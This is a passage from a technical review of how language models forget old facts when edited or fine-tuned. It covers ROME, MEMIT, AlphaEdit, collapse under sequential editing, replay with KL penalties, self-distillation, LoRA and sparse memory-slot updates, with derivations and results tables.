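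The edited versions of three models almost always preferred the new answer. When a mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the entries in one weight matrix, they preferred the original answer for 68% to 82% of unseen edits. Their top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask only deletes weights and was tested on unseen edits, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the original answers.

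Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact by making later attention layers respond too strongly to the edited signal. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights, although the researchers call those weights necessary for editing.

Old facts unsurprisingly survive these edits, because ROME changes one layer and MEMIT a few, leaving any part of the fact stored in other layers unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so the result does not show that damage from fine-tuning is equally reversible.

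### The case for real erasure

Most of these experiments stop after relatively little new training, when old facts are most likely to have survived. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* followed small transformers for much longer. The models first learned an artificial language in which every symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, and were then fine-tuned on text that used only some of these variants. They soon stopped producing the missing variants but could still interpret them. The internal states for missing and retained variants grew apart only after orders of magnitude more steps. Predictions from text containing the missing variants got worse at the same time, so the models had lost knowledge and not just stopped using it.

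The two losses depend differently on the learning rate η. Suppression comes from a consistent push, which moves the weights about ηt in t steps, so the number of steps it takes is proportional to 1/η. Erasure comes later, from random noise in the updates. As in a random walk, this noise moves the weights only about η√t in t steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would double the number of steps until suppression and quadruple the number until erasure.

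The measurements fit both relations. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the later loss, which also suggests that drift was the cause. A transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay between the two losses. These experiments concern rules of grammar and whole languages. Individual facts may fade sooner because fewer examples support them.

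This may partly explain why so much survived in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiments. They fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.000005, 200 times lower than in the original training. They also found spurious forgetting at other learning rates, but the 96% recovery comes from this one. In the small memory studied in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, removing the common shift likewise restored almost everything at first but less later, as fact-specific drift built up.

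A model that can't store both old and new knowledge must erase some of it, as in the heavily trained small models of Marek and colleagues. Neither a new prompt nor retraining on other facts could recover everything such a model loses.

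## Does closed-form rank-one editing avoid the damage?

A gradient step on one new fact disturbs each old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, no matter how many old facts have keys in the same direction. A closed-form edit is the weight change that stores the new fact while disturbing typical old keys least. For a single fact, this avoids most of the damage that fine-tuning on that fact alone would do. But when researchers apply the original formulas hundreds or thousands of times in a row, models forget earlier edits and eventually stop working.

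### Minimizing the disturbance to old keys

The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the output matrix W of one feed-forward block as an associative memory. Let k and v be the key and value of the new fact, and let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ be the old keys. The weight change Δ has to supply the missing part of the value, so Δk = v − Wk. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the error-correcting rule picks the smallest. ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for the old keys least, so it minimizes

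$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\Delta k_i\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top), \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i k_i^\top ,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C is the covariance of the old keys (without subtracting their mean), and it records how heavily they use each direction.

The method of Lagrange multipliers solves this problem. With a vector Λ of multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative of

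$$\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) - \Lambda^\top(\Delta k - (v - Wk))$$

with respect to Δ to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^\top$, and therefore $\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$. The constraint then fixes Λ, and the edit is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The update is rank-one, meaning it is a single outer product, like a gradient step on one fact. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update, so an average over a sample of keys works as well as the full sum.

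Meng and colleagues minimize the squared error on the old values instead of the change in the old outputs. Minimizing either one gives the same edit if W already stores the old values with the least possible squared error, as Meng and colleagues assume.

The output for an old key k′ changes by a share of the correction v − Wk equal to

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

Under the error-correcting rule with keys of length one, that share is the plain overlap $k^\top k'$. The two rules agree if the old keys use all directions equally.

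### Common directions gain and rare ones lose

The following example does not come from the literature. Suppose that 100 old facts have the key (1, 0) and one has the key (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The new key is (0.6, 0.8).

| Old key | Share of the correction, error-correcting rule | Share of the correction, ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), shared by 100 facts | 60% | 0.9% |
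| (0, 1), one fact | 80% | 124% |

ROME cuts the total squared disturbance from 36.6 to 1.6 times the squared correction. Its formula reduces disturbance along common directions by allowing more along rare ones, so the 100 common facts hardly change, but the rare fact changes by more than the correction meant for the new fact.

This should help against the common shift that Palit and colleagues described, because a component that all keys share is the most common direction. Another calculation, not an experiment, suggests that in their minimal memory the average share an old fact receives would fall from 50% to 0.8%, while the random variation around that average would stay at about 8 or 9 percentage points. A ROME edit would therefore avoid nearly all of the common shift but not the fact-specific drift.

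Nobody has a list of the keys that a language model learned in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C once from a sample of Wikipedia text. The estimate reflects how often each direction occurs in the text, not how many facts depend on that direction. A fact about an obscure town may therefore get little protection, and a test that averages over many facts could miss the damage.

### Where the key and value come from

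Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to choose which matrix to edit. Working with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 of those points on average, and feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that position.

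The key is the list of responses inside the chosen block at the subject's last token. These responses depend on the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues average them over about 50 short random passages that end with the subject. Because the key represents only the subject, France has the same key whether the question is about its capital or its language. The value therefore has to encode all of France's attributes.

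Gradient descent, rather than a formula, finds the value, a vector that makes the model produce the new answer when it replaces the block's normal output. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "France is a", to keep the new capital from altering what else the model associates with France. Because the search adjusts only this vector and leaves the weights unchanged, other facts can be damaged only once the formula writes the result into W.

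A ROME edit changes only the matrix that receives the keys, so the keys at that layer stay the same, whereas fine-tuning the whole network changes them.

### Writing many facts at once

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts with MEMIT. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the corresponding corrections in a matrix R. Instead of requiring every new key to return its exact value, MEMIT minimizes the errors on new and old facts together:

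$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta k\|^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over old keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^\top].$$

The weight λ sets how much the old knowledge counts. At its typical value of 15,000, the old knowledge counts as much as 15,000 facts with typical keys.

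A larger λ protects old facts partly by writing less of the new one. For a single new fact, MEMIT writes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the correction, where $q = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$. This is 39% if $C_0$ is the covariance from the example above, and the rare old key then receives 49% of the correction instead of 124%.

MEMIT makes up for partial writes by editing several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It edits the lowest layer first, then measures how much of the desired change is still missing and assigns a share of that to the next layer. Each edit also changes the keys in the layers above it, including those MEMIT has yet to edit. ROME avoids this side effect by editing only one layer.

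### The first comparisons with fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if the edited model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. To measure damage, they checked whether the model still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that share it, such as other physicists.

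| Model and method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | True answer preferred for neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
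| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

In GPT-J, fine-tuning lowered the score on neighboring facts by 73 points, while ROME lowered it by 4. Limiting the weight changes during fine-tuning protected these facts about as well as ROME did, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the wording changed.

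These results compare ROME with a harsh kind of fine-tuning, in which each run trained one layer on a single statement. Training on varied examples might have done less damage, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

MEMIT also did better than fine-tuning at 10,000 facts. Meng and colleagues wrote the facts into GPT-J as one batch, and the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of them. Its score on neighbors fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, so the edit still did some damage. Fine-tuning on the same facts reduced the neighbor score to 46.9% and left the model writing very repetitive text. Ten thousand ROME edits in sequence brought all three scores to about 50%, as random preferences would.

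### What happens after many edits in a row

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied this decline as they wrote CounterFact statements into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another, never editing the same subject twice.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got more neighboring facts wrong. Then, after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits, it lost almost all earlier edits at once, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited.

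Gupta and colleagues traced this collapse to single *disabling edits*, which moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The same edits also broke a fresh copy of the model, so accumulated damage was not the cause. *Rebuilding ROME*, a follow-up from the same year, presents reimplementations of ROME intended to resolve the collapse, so part of the problem may lie in the original code rather than the formula.

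MEMIT lasted longer than ROME and forgot only about a third as many earlier edits, but it too collapsed in GPT-J, after about 1,400 edits. In this case, the edits that preceded the collapse did not harm a fresh model in this way, so the damage must have built up over time.

Fine-tuning on one fact at a time, with limited weight changes, never caused a sudden collapse. But at any point it retained only a handful of earlier edits, far fewer than ROME did before it collapsed. The closed-form edit therefore worked better for facts presented one at a time and never repeated, at least for the first hundred or so.

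Gupta and colleagues also tested whether edited facts carried over to other formats. After successful edits written as questions, the model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time when completing a sentence. In one case, it had learned that Martha Neumark was born in 1904 but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

Later studies link the decline to growth in the edited weights. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the loss of general ability to noise from ROME edits that moves the matrix away from its original state. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the edited matrices of Llama 3 8B grew steadily. Stopping the optimization early and penalizing large weights allowed 10,000 edits in a row without a loss on general tasks.

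The usual tests of editing can miss a collapse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of the five, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell to chance, although every edit had succeeded and the test of unrelated facts showed no damage. Editing also did subtler damage to how models choose between an answer they remember and a different one in a document. Among the choices a model was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, even for facts that no edit had touched.

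### Why the errors accumulate

The original formulas use a covariance C that Meng and colleagues estimated before the first edit. After an edit, the new fact's key should count as an old key, but C doesn't include it, so nothing in the formulas stops the next edit from disturbing the new fact.

Steering edits away from common directions may increase interference between edits, because it pushes them into the same rare directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second edit has the key (0.8, 0.6). The first edited fact would receive 96% of the second correction under the error-correcting rule and 132% under ROME.

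Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how to write facts one at a time and still end up with the same weights as MEMIT's batch formula. Let $A_j$ be $C_0$ plus the outer products of the first j new keys with themselves. For the next fact, with key k and value v, the editor first updates this record and then the weights:

$$A_{j+1} = A_j + k k^\top, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + (v - W_j k)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

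A short calculation shows why this works. Let $\Delta_j$ be the batch solution for the first j facts, and let $r_i = v_i - W_0 k_i$ be the correction for fact i relative to the original weights $W_0$. The batch formula says that $\Delta_j A_j = \sum_{i \le j} r_i k_i^\top$. Adding the next fact, with correction r, gives

$$\Delta_{j+1} A_{j+1} = \Delta_j A_j + r k^\top = \Delta_j A_{j+1} + (r - \Delta_j k)\,k^\top .$$

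The last bracket equals $v - W_j k$, the error that remains after all earlier edits. Multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives the update above. The editor needs to store only the matrix $A$, not the earlier facts, and $A$ stays the same size however many facts are added.

Liu and colleagues also derive how large the weights can grow. Their example is a memory with a single weight, where every edit has the key 1 and requires the same correction r. An editor with a fixed covariance moves the weight by 50r after 100 edits and by 5,000r after 10,000. An editor that adds past keys to the covariance but doesn't account for what earlier edits corrected moves it by 4.2r and 8.8r. The exact update moves it by 0.99r after 100 edits and by almost exactly r after 10,000. These are worst cases, because an editor that measured its error on the current weights would have less to correct each time.

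The order was the same in their experiments with larger models. Editors with a fixed covariance typically failed within a few hundred edits, and those that recorded past keys lasted for thousands. The exact version still worked after 10,000 edits.

### What exact updating requires

The exact update matches the batch solution only if each fact's key and value stay fixed, so the editor has to keep a copy of the original model and compute every key and value from it. The guarantee covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers with separate targets, but not MEMIT's usual procedure, in which edits to lower layers change the keys and corrections for higher layers.

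Rounding errors matter too. The table shows the results after Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact statements into Qwen3 8B using standard 32-bit numbers.

| How the editor calculates the weights | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| All facts in one batch | 91.3% |
| Updates the inverse of A and the weights step by step | 81.2% |
| Recomputes the inverse each time, updates the weights step by step | 88.2% |
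| Keeps running sums, recomputes the weights from the original matrix each time | 91.3% |

The first of the step-by-step methods is faster because it never inverts a large matrix from scratch, but each rounding error carries over into all later edits.

Even without rounding errors, exact updating does not remove interference between facts. The success rate was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Between those two points, the share of unrelated prompts on which the model gave its original answer fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. The MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Exact updating removes the extra damage from writing facts separately, but the best joint solution is still a compromise between old and new facts.

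### Keeping edits out of the old keys' directions

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts edits to directions that old keys do not use. These directions form the *null space* of the old keys. If P is the matrix that projects any vector onto that space, then $P k_i = 0$ for every old key, so a weight change of the form ΔP leaves all the old outputs exactly as they were. For new keys K and corrections R, Liu and colleagues write the resulting edit as

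$$R K^\top P\,(K K^\top P + \mu I)^{-1},$$

where the small constant μ keeps the inverse stable. They derive this form from the batch formula by letting the weight on old knowledge grow without limit.

A large model's keys may use every direction at least a little, which leaves no exact null space. If so, a practical editor has to treat rarely used directions as free. Like ROME, projection then protects common directions at the expense of rare ones, but it protects the common ones completely. In the two-dimensional example, treating (0, 1) as free reduces the disturbance to the 100 common facts from 0.9% to zero and raises it for the rare fact from 124% to 125%.

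AlphaEdit must also track its own edits, because each new fact uses up part of the null space. It does so by adding the keys of past edits to its formula, while *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space as edits accumulate. After 2,000 edits in each of three models, EvoEdit ranked first or second on nearly every measure.

This protection does not extend to later ordinary fine-tuning, which is not constrained to avoid the space in which AlphaEdit stores its facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning usually weakens edits, including AlphaEdit's. There were exceptions, such as a set of 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL whose success rate rose by 3.4 points after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

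### Fine-tuning gets a fairer test

Later work has reversed the original ranking in some settings. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods under conditions closer to real use, with facts arriving one at a time. A fine-tuning method called FT-M stored 40.5% of the facts on average, while the other methods averaged 9.3%.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that researchers had been running fine-tuning badly. In editing studies, researchers usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning to it. Ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes over the whole set. Yang and colleagues compared the two schedules using FT-M on three models and two sets of 1,000 facts. Training on one fact at a time stored between 41% and 80% of the facts, while repeated passes stored at least 99.7%.

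In one of these runs, the facts were divided into five groups. After training on one fact at a time, the model recalled 51% of the first group, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the last. An error-correcting memory loses facts in the same order. Repeated passes brought every group to at least 97%, as the theory of revisiting facts predicts.

Repeated passes alone did not protect the models' general abilities, so Yang and colleagues also averaged the gradients of several facts before each step and trained only a small part of the network, usually one feed-forward matrix. Training all the weights, or several layers at once, gave poor results. Like ROME, their method changes only one small part of the model, but it uses gradient descent instead of a closed-form formula.

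The comparison with closed-form editors used 3,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for continual editing. General ability here means the average score on five tests, including MMLU and math problems.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, facts stored | Llama 3 8B, general ability | Qwen 2.5 7B, facts stored | Qwen 2.5 7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.3% | – | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 10.8% | 23.6% | 31.0% | 47.9% |
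| AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 54.1% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| Localized fine-tuning | 98.9% | 56.9% | 99.4% | 59.8% |

AlphaEdit preserved Llama's general ability but ruined Qwen's, so its protection depends heavily on the model. Localized fine-tuning also scaled much further. After training on 100,000 facts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 99.8% of them correctly, and its general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. When the wording changed, it answered only 57.6% correctly.

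This success depends on having all the facts available at once. When a new fact arrives, Yang and colleagues propose adding it to the earlier facts and fine-tuning again on the whole set. The closed-form editors in the comparison worked through the facts in sequence, so the test favored fine-tuning. MEMIT does much better when it writes the facts as a batch. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it stored 90.9% of 10,000 question-and-answer facts in Qwen3 8B, although their scoring was more lenient.

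Yang and colleagues' comparison also omits how often models get neighboring facts wrong, the measure on which ROME first stood out. It covers only how well models learn the new facts and how well they perform in general. A model can keep its average score on broad tests while losing the facts most similar to the new ones, which are the facts most at risk when keys overlap.

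## What lets a model learn new facts while losing fewer old ones?

When a model is fine-tuned only on new facts, the training objective doesn't penalize forgetting old ones. Researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by changing the objective so that it does, restricting which weights can change, or taking smaller steps. A model that learns less usually forgets less too, so the most informative comparisons are between models that have learned the same amount.

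### Replaying old facts

Mixing old facts into the training data restores the gradient that maintains their margins, which is missing when a model trains only on new facts. Zucchet and colleagues replayed biographies of the original 64,000 people at various rates while training on those of 4,000 new people. With replay, the model had forgotten less by the end of training, but its recall of the old facts still dropped sharply at the start. The researchers write in a figure caption that replay did not reduce this initial drop, but in the main text that it partly did.

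The drop probably occurs because replaying a fact that the model already recalls confidently produces almost no gradient. The new facts' gradients are largest at the start of training, so they lower the old fact's margin before replay begins to protect it.

Replay can also take a lot of compute. If the model saw all 68,000 people equally often, 94% of the training examples would be about people it had already learned about. Real pretraining datasets are far larger, and most developers of open models have not published theirs.

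### Replay without the old data

A language model can generate a substitute, because pretraining taught it to imitate the text it was trained on. Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model, sampled text from it and added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{replay}} .$$

In a first test, a transformer with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training, but did not fall when training included replay text sampled from earlier versions of the model.

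The replay term can take two forms. One is ordinary next-token training on the sampled text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p(y)} .$$

On text sampled from the old model, next-token training and training on the KL divergence have the same gradient on average, but next-token training is noisier. If the old and new models both give Italy a probability of 0.7 and France 0.3 as the next word, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. Next-token training instead treats the one sampled word as the right answer. In 70% of samples that word is Italy, and training raises Italy's score with a strength of 0.3. In the other 30% it is France, and training raises France's score with a strength of 0.7.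 These updates cancel on average, but each one still moves the weights.

Marek and colleagues compared a KL penalty with next-token replay in a 205-million-parameter model that they pretrained on general web text and fine-tuned on mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether applied to real pretraining text or generated text, but next-token replay was only slightly worse.

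The difference was larger when the researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Chat models normally respond to a user, so it is not obvious how to get a representative sample of text from one. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it generated what looked like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. When they fine-tuned the model with a KL penalty on this text, its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

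A KL penalty on the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well. But next-token training on the same data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text. The KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions, so the choice of text matters less.

These experiments measured forgetting by the error on text and benchmark scores, not by testing individual facts. Randomly replayed text will rarely mention an obscure town, so replay protects what the model knows about that town mainly through similar keys. Replay also cannot make room in a model that has run out of capacity.

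### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues penalize changes in the model's outputs too, but on the fine-tuning questions themselves, so they need no generated text. At each token of the training data, their loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}(z_{\text{old}}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\operatorname{softmax}(z/\tau)\right),$$

where z is the list of the model's scores and $z_{\text{old}}$ comes from a frozen earlier copy, called the teacher. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between scores affect the penalty. They first train for one epoch on the 8,000 known facts, which teaches the model the question format, and freeze the result as the teacher. They then train on the mixture of known and unknown facts with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues used distillation to write new facts, not to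 protect old ones.

On a new question the teacher is usually wrong, so the two parts of the loss conflict. A short calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the model can still learn the fact. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the loss on a question with correct answer a is lowest when

$$p_y = \tfrac12\left(\mathbf 1[y=a] + p_{\text{old}}(y)\right).$$

The new answer therefore ends up with at least half the probability, enough to rank first, and then the gradient vanishes. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the new answer's margin would keep growing. In the two-dimensional example, the probability of Greece for Bergadena would settle at 0.58. Milan's margin would fall from 2 to 0.45, so both correct answers would rank first. With τ = 0.5, as in the experiments, Milan's margin would be about 0.26.

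Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with LoRA and three penalties on the weights. Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero. An L2 anchor penalizes the squared distance from an earlier copy of the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but puts a larger penalty on changes to weights that mattered more for old data. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose recall of held-out old facts peaked at about 93%.

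| Method | Old facts recalled at the end | New facts recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, best strength | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 anchor | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC, best strength | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, best rank | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Stronger weight penalties protected old facts only by making the model learn fewer new ones. The strongest EWC penalty raised recall of old facts to 86.9% but cut recall of new facts to 44.4%. Self-distillation has a similar tradeoff, since a higher λ reduces forgetting but slows learning, but it achieves a much better balance between the two. It also requires running the teacher on every batch and choosing when to freeze it. When Kaplan and colleagues froze the teacher before any fine-tuning, the model learned new facts more slowly and recalled fewer old ones than with any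 later teacher, perhaps because the penalty also slowed its learning of the question format.

Self-distillation helped more with facts that the model had recalled under only some prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation kept it at about 58%. Self-distillation did not help with facts the model knew only weakly. In the two larger models, recall of well-known facts stayed near 95% with self-distillation but was 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the Alpaca instructions, accuracy on old facts ended at 85.2% instead of 79.5%, a difference of 13 test questions, and the quality of the model's answers did not measurably fall.

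### Why penalties on the weights do less

In a linear memory, the smallest weight change that stores a new fact is the error-correcting write, which disturbs each old fact in proportion to the overlap between its key and the new key. A penalty on the size of the change therefore favors a write that causes interference. Kaplan and colleagues similarly point out that the size of the gradient step depends on the new key and the new answer but not on any old key, so an L2 penalty penalizes a write for Bergadena like a write for a random identifier.

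EWC uses information about old data, but its usual form scores each weight separately, while the overlap between facts depends on combinations of weights. Suppose an old fact has the key (0.71, 0.71) and a new one has the key (0.71, −0.71). The keys are perpendicular, so writing the new fact leaves the old one intact. But both weights matter equally to the old fact, so EWC penalizes this harmless change as much as one along the old key. EWC was also at a disadvantage here because the researchers had no pretraining data, so they estimated each weight's importance from known facts in the training set.

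A penalty on outputs measures the damage more directly. If a weight change Δ alters the score of answer y for key k by $\delta_y = u_y^\top \Delta k$, then for small changes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_{y\sim p_{\text{old}}}(\delta_y),$$

where the variance weights each answer by its old probability. The penalty is zero if the change does not respond to the key at all. Averaged over many old keys, it resembles the disturbance that ROME minimizes by formula. Replay with a KL penalty thus uses gradient descent to pursue roughly the same goal as a closed-form edit.

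The formula also suggests that changes to very unlikely answers should matter little. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 name-like facts by applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. These tokens make up 0.05% of the vocabulary but hold over 90% of the probability. Forgetting fell to about 3 points, as with the full penalty, and the model learned new facts at the same pace. When they applied the penalty to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

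This argument explains replay better than it explains self-distillation, whose penalty covers only questions in the training batch. Kaplan and colleagues reason that self-distillation protects other old facts because those facts have keys similar to the keys of the training questions. The known facts in their data probably help in this way, and limiting how far each new answer's probability rises should also help. Their comparison does not separate these effects, because none of the alternatives stops training on a new fact once its answer is likely enough for the model to choose it.

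### Does LoRA forget less?

Another approach is to leave most weights alone. Training only the attention weights protects old facts but stores almost no new ones. Null-space projection protects only the directions it assigns to old keys. LoRA, the most common compromise, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, which limits the rank of the change, often to 16 or 64.

It is not obvious why limiting the rank of LoRA's update should prevent interference. A gradient step on one fact is already rank-one, so a rank limit of 16 still allows the write that damages the fact about Milan. With thousands of new facts, LoRA also has to fit all their writes into a few input directions, which could make them interfere more.

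Results vary widely. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several language tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by only 0.6 points with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). But average accuracy at the end was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so the LoRA model had learned the tasks less well and had less to forget.

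LoRA's advantage in forgetting less shrinks or disappears when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, the advantage was about 5 points. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no consistent advantage when teaching new knowledge to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, the model learned 168 answers with either method, and forgot 188 with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On a medical exam, it learned two more answers with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but forgot 22 more.

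Much of the disagreement over whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning comes from the choice of learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B at many learning rates and tested the models at several points in training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that LoRA "learns less and forgets less". Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they used only the learning rate at which each method learned best, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less.

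Comparing methods at the same learning rate can put LoRA at a disadvantage, because it often needs a larger rate than full fine-tuning. In Marek and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, but all methods used the same small learning rate.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA based on datasets that represent the old domain, which improved the tradeoff between learning and forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B. Using more of these datasets led to less forgetting. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, making successive LoRA updates more orthogonal brought no clear gain, while using varied examples for later facts made a much larger difference.

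### Updating a few memory slots

One can limit which stored values an update changes instead of limiting the update's rank. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a lookup table with a million slots replaces one feed-forward block. Each slot has a key and a value. For every token, each of four lookups finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and returns a weighted sum of their values.

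During fine-tuning, only some of these values change. Lin and colleagues count how often the current batch reads each slot and compare this with 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. They score slot i by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{B+1}{b(i)+1},$$

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads the slot, B is the number of background batches and b(i) is how many of them read it. Search engines use a similar score, called TF-IDF, to find words that are typical of one document but rare elsewhere. Training then updates only the values in the highest-scoring slots.

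The list of weights on all the slots now plays the role that the key played for a single matrix, and almost all of these weights are zero. Writing a new fact affects an old one only if the model reads one of the updated slots when recalling the old fact. Updating slots that the model rarely reads when processing ordinary text reduces this overlap further.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of one fact. They measured forgetting by the drop in the model's F1 score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given and expected answers. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates, which changed 500 memory slots at a time and learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

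These are relative losses from a low starting point, since the ordinary model's F1 was only about 0.14 when training barely changed the model. The methods also used different optimizers. Sparse updates worked best with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the other two methods worked best with AdamW, a version of Adam. When all three used AdamW, sparse updates still caused less forgetting. With SGD, the other methods caused less forgetting at low learning rates, but the model did not learn the new facts as well as it did with sparse updates.

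How much a model with a memory layer forgets depends on which slots are updated. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than updating only those it read unusually often compared with ordinary text. Choosing slots by how often the batch read them, without that comparison, also caused more forgetting. But the comparison has the same weakness as ROME's covariance, because it protects slots that much of the old text uses but not a slot that stores one obscure fact.

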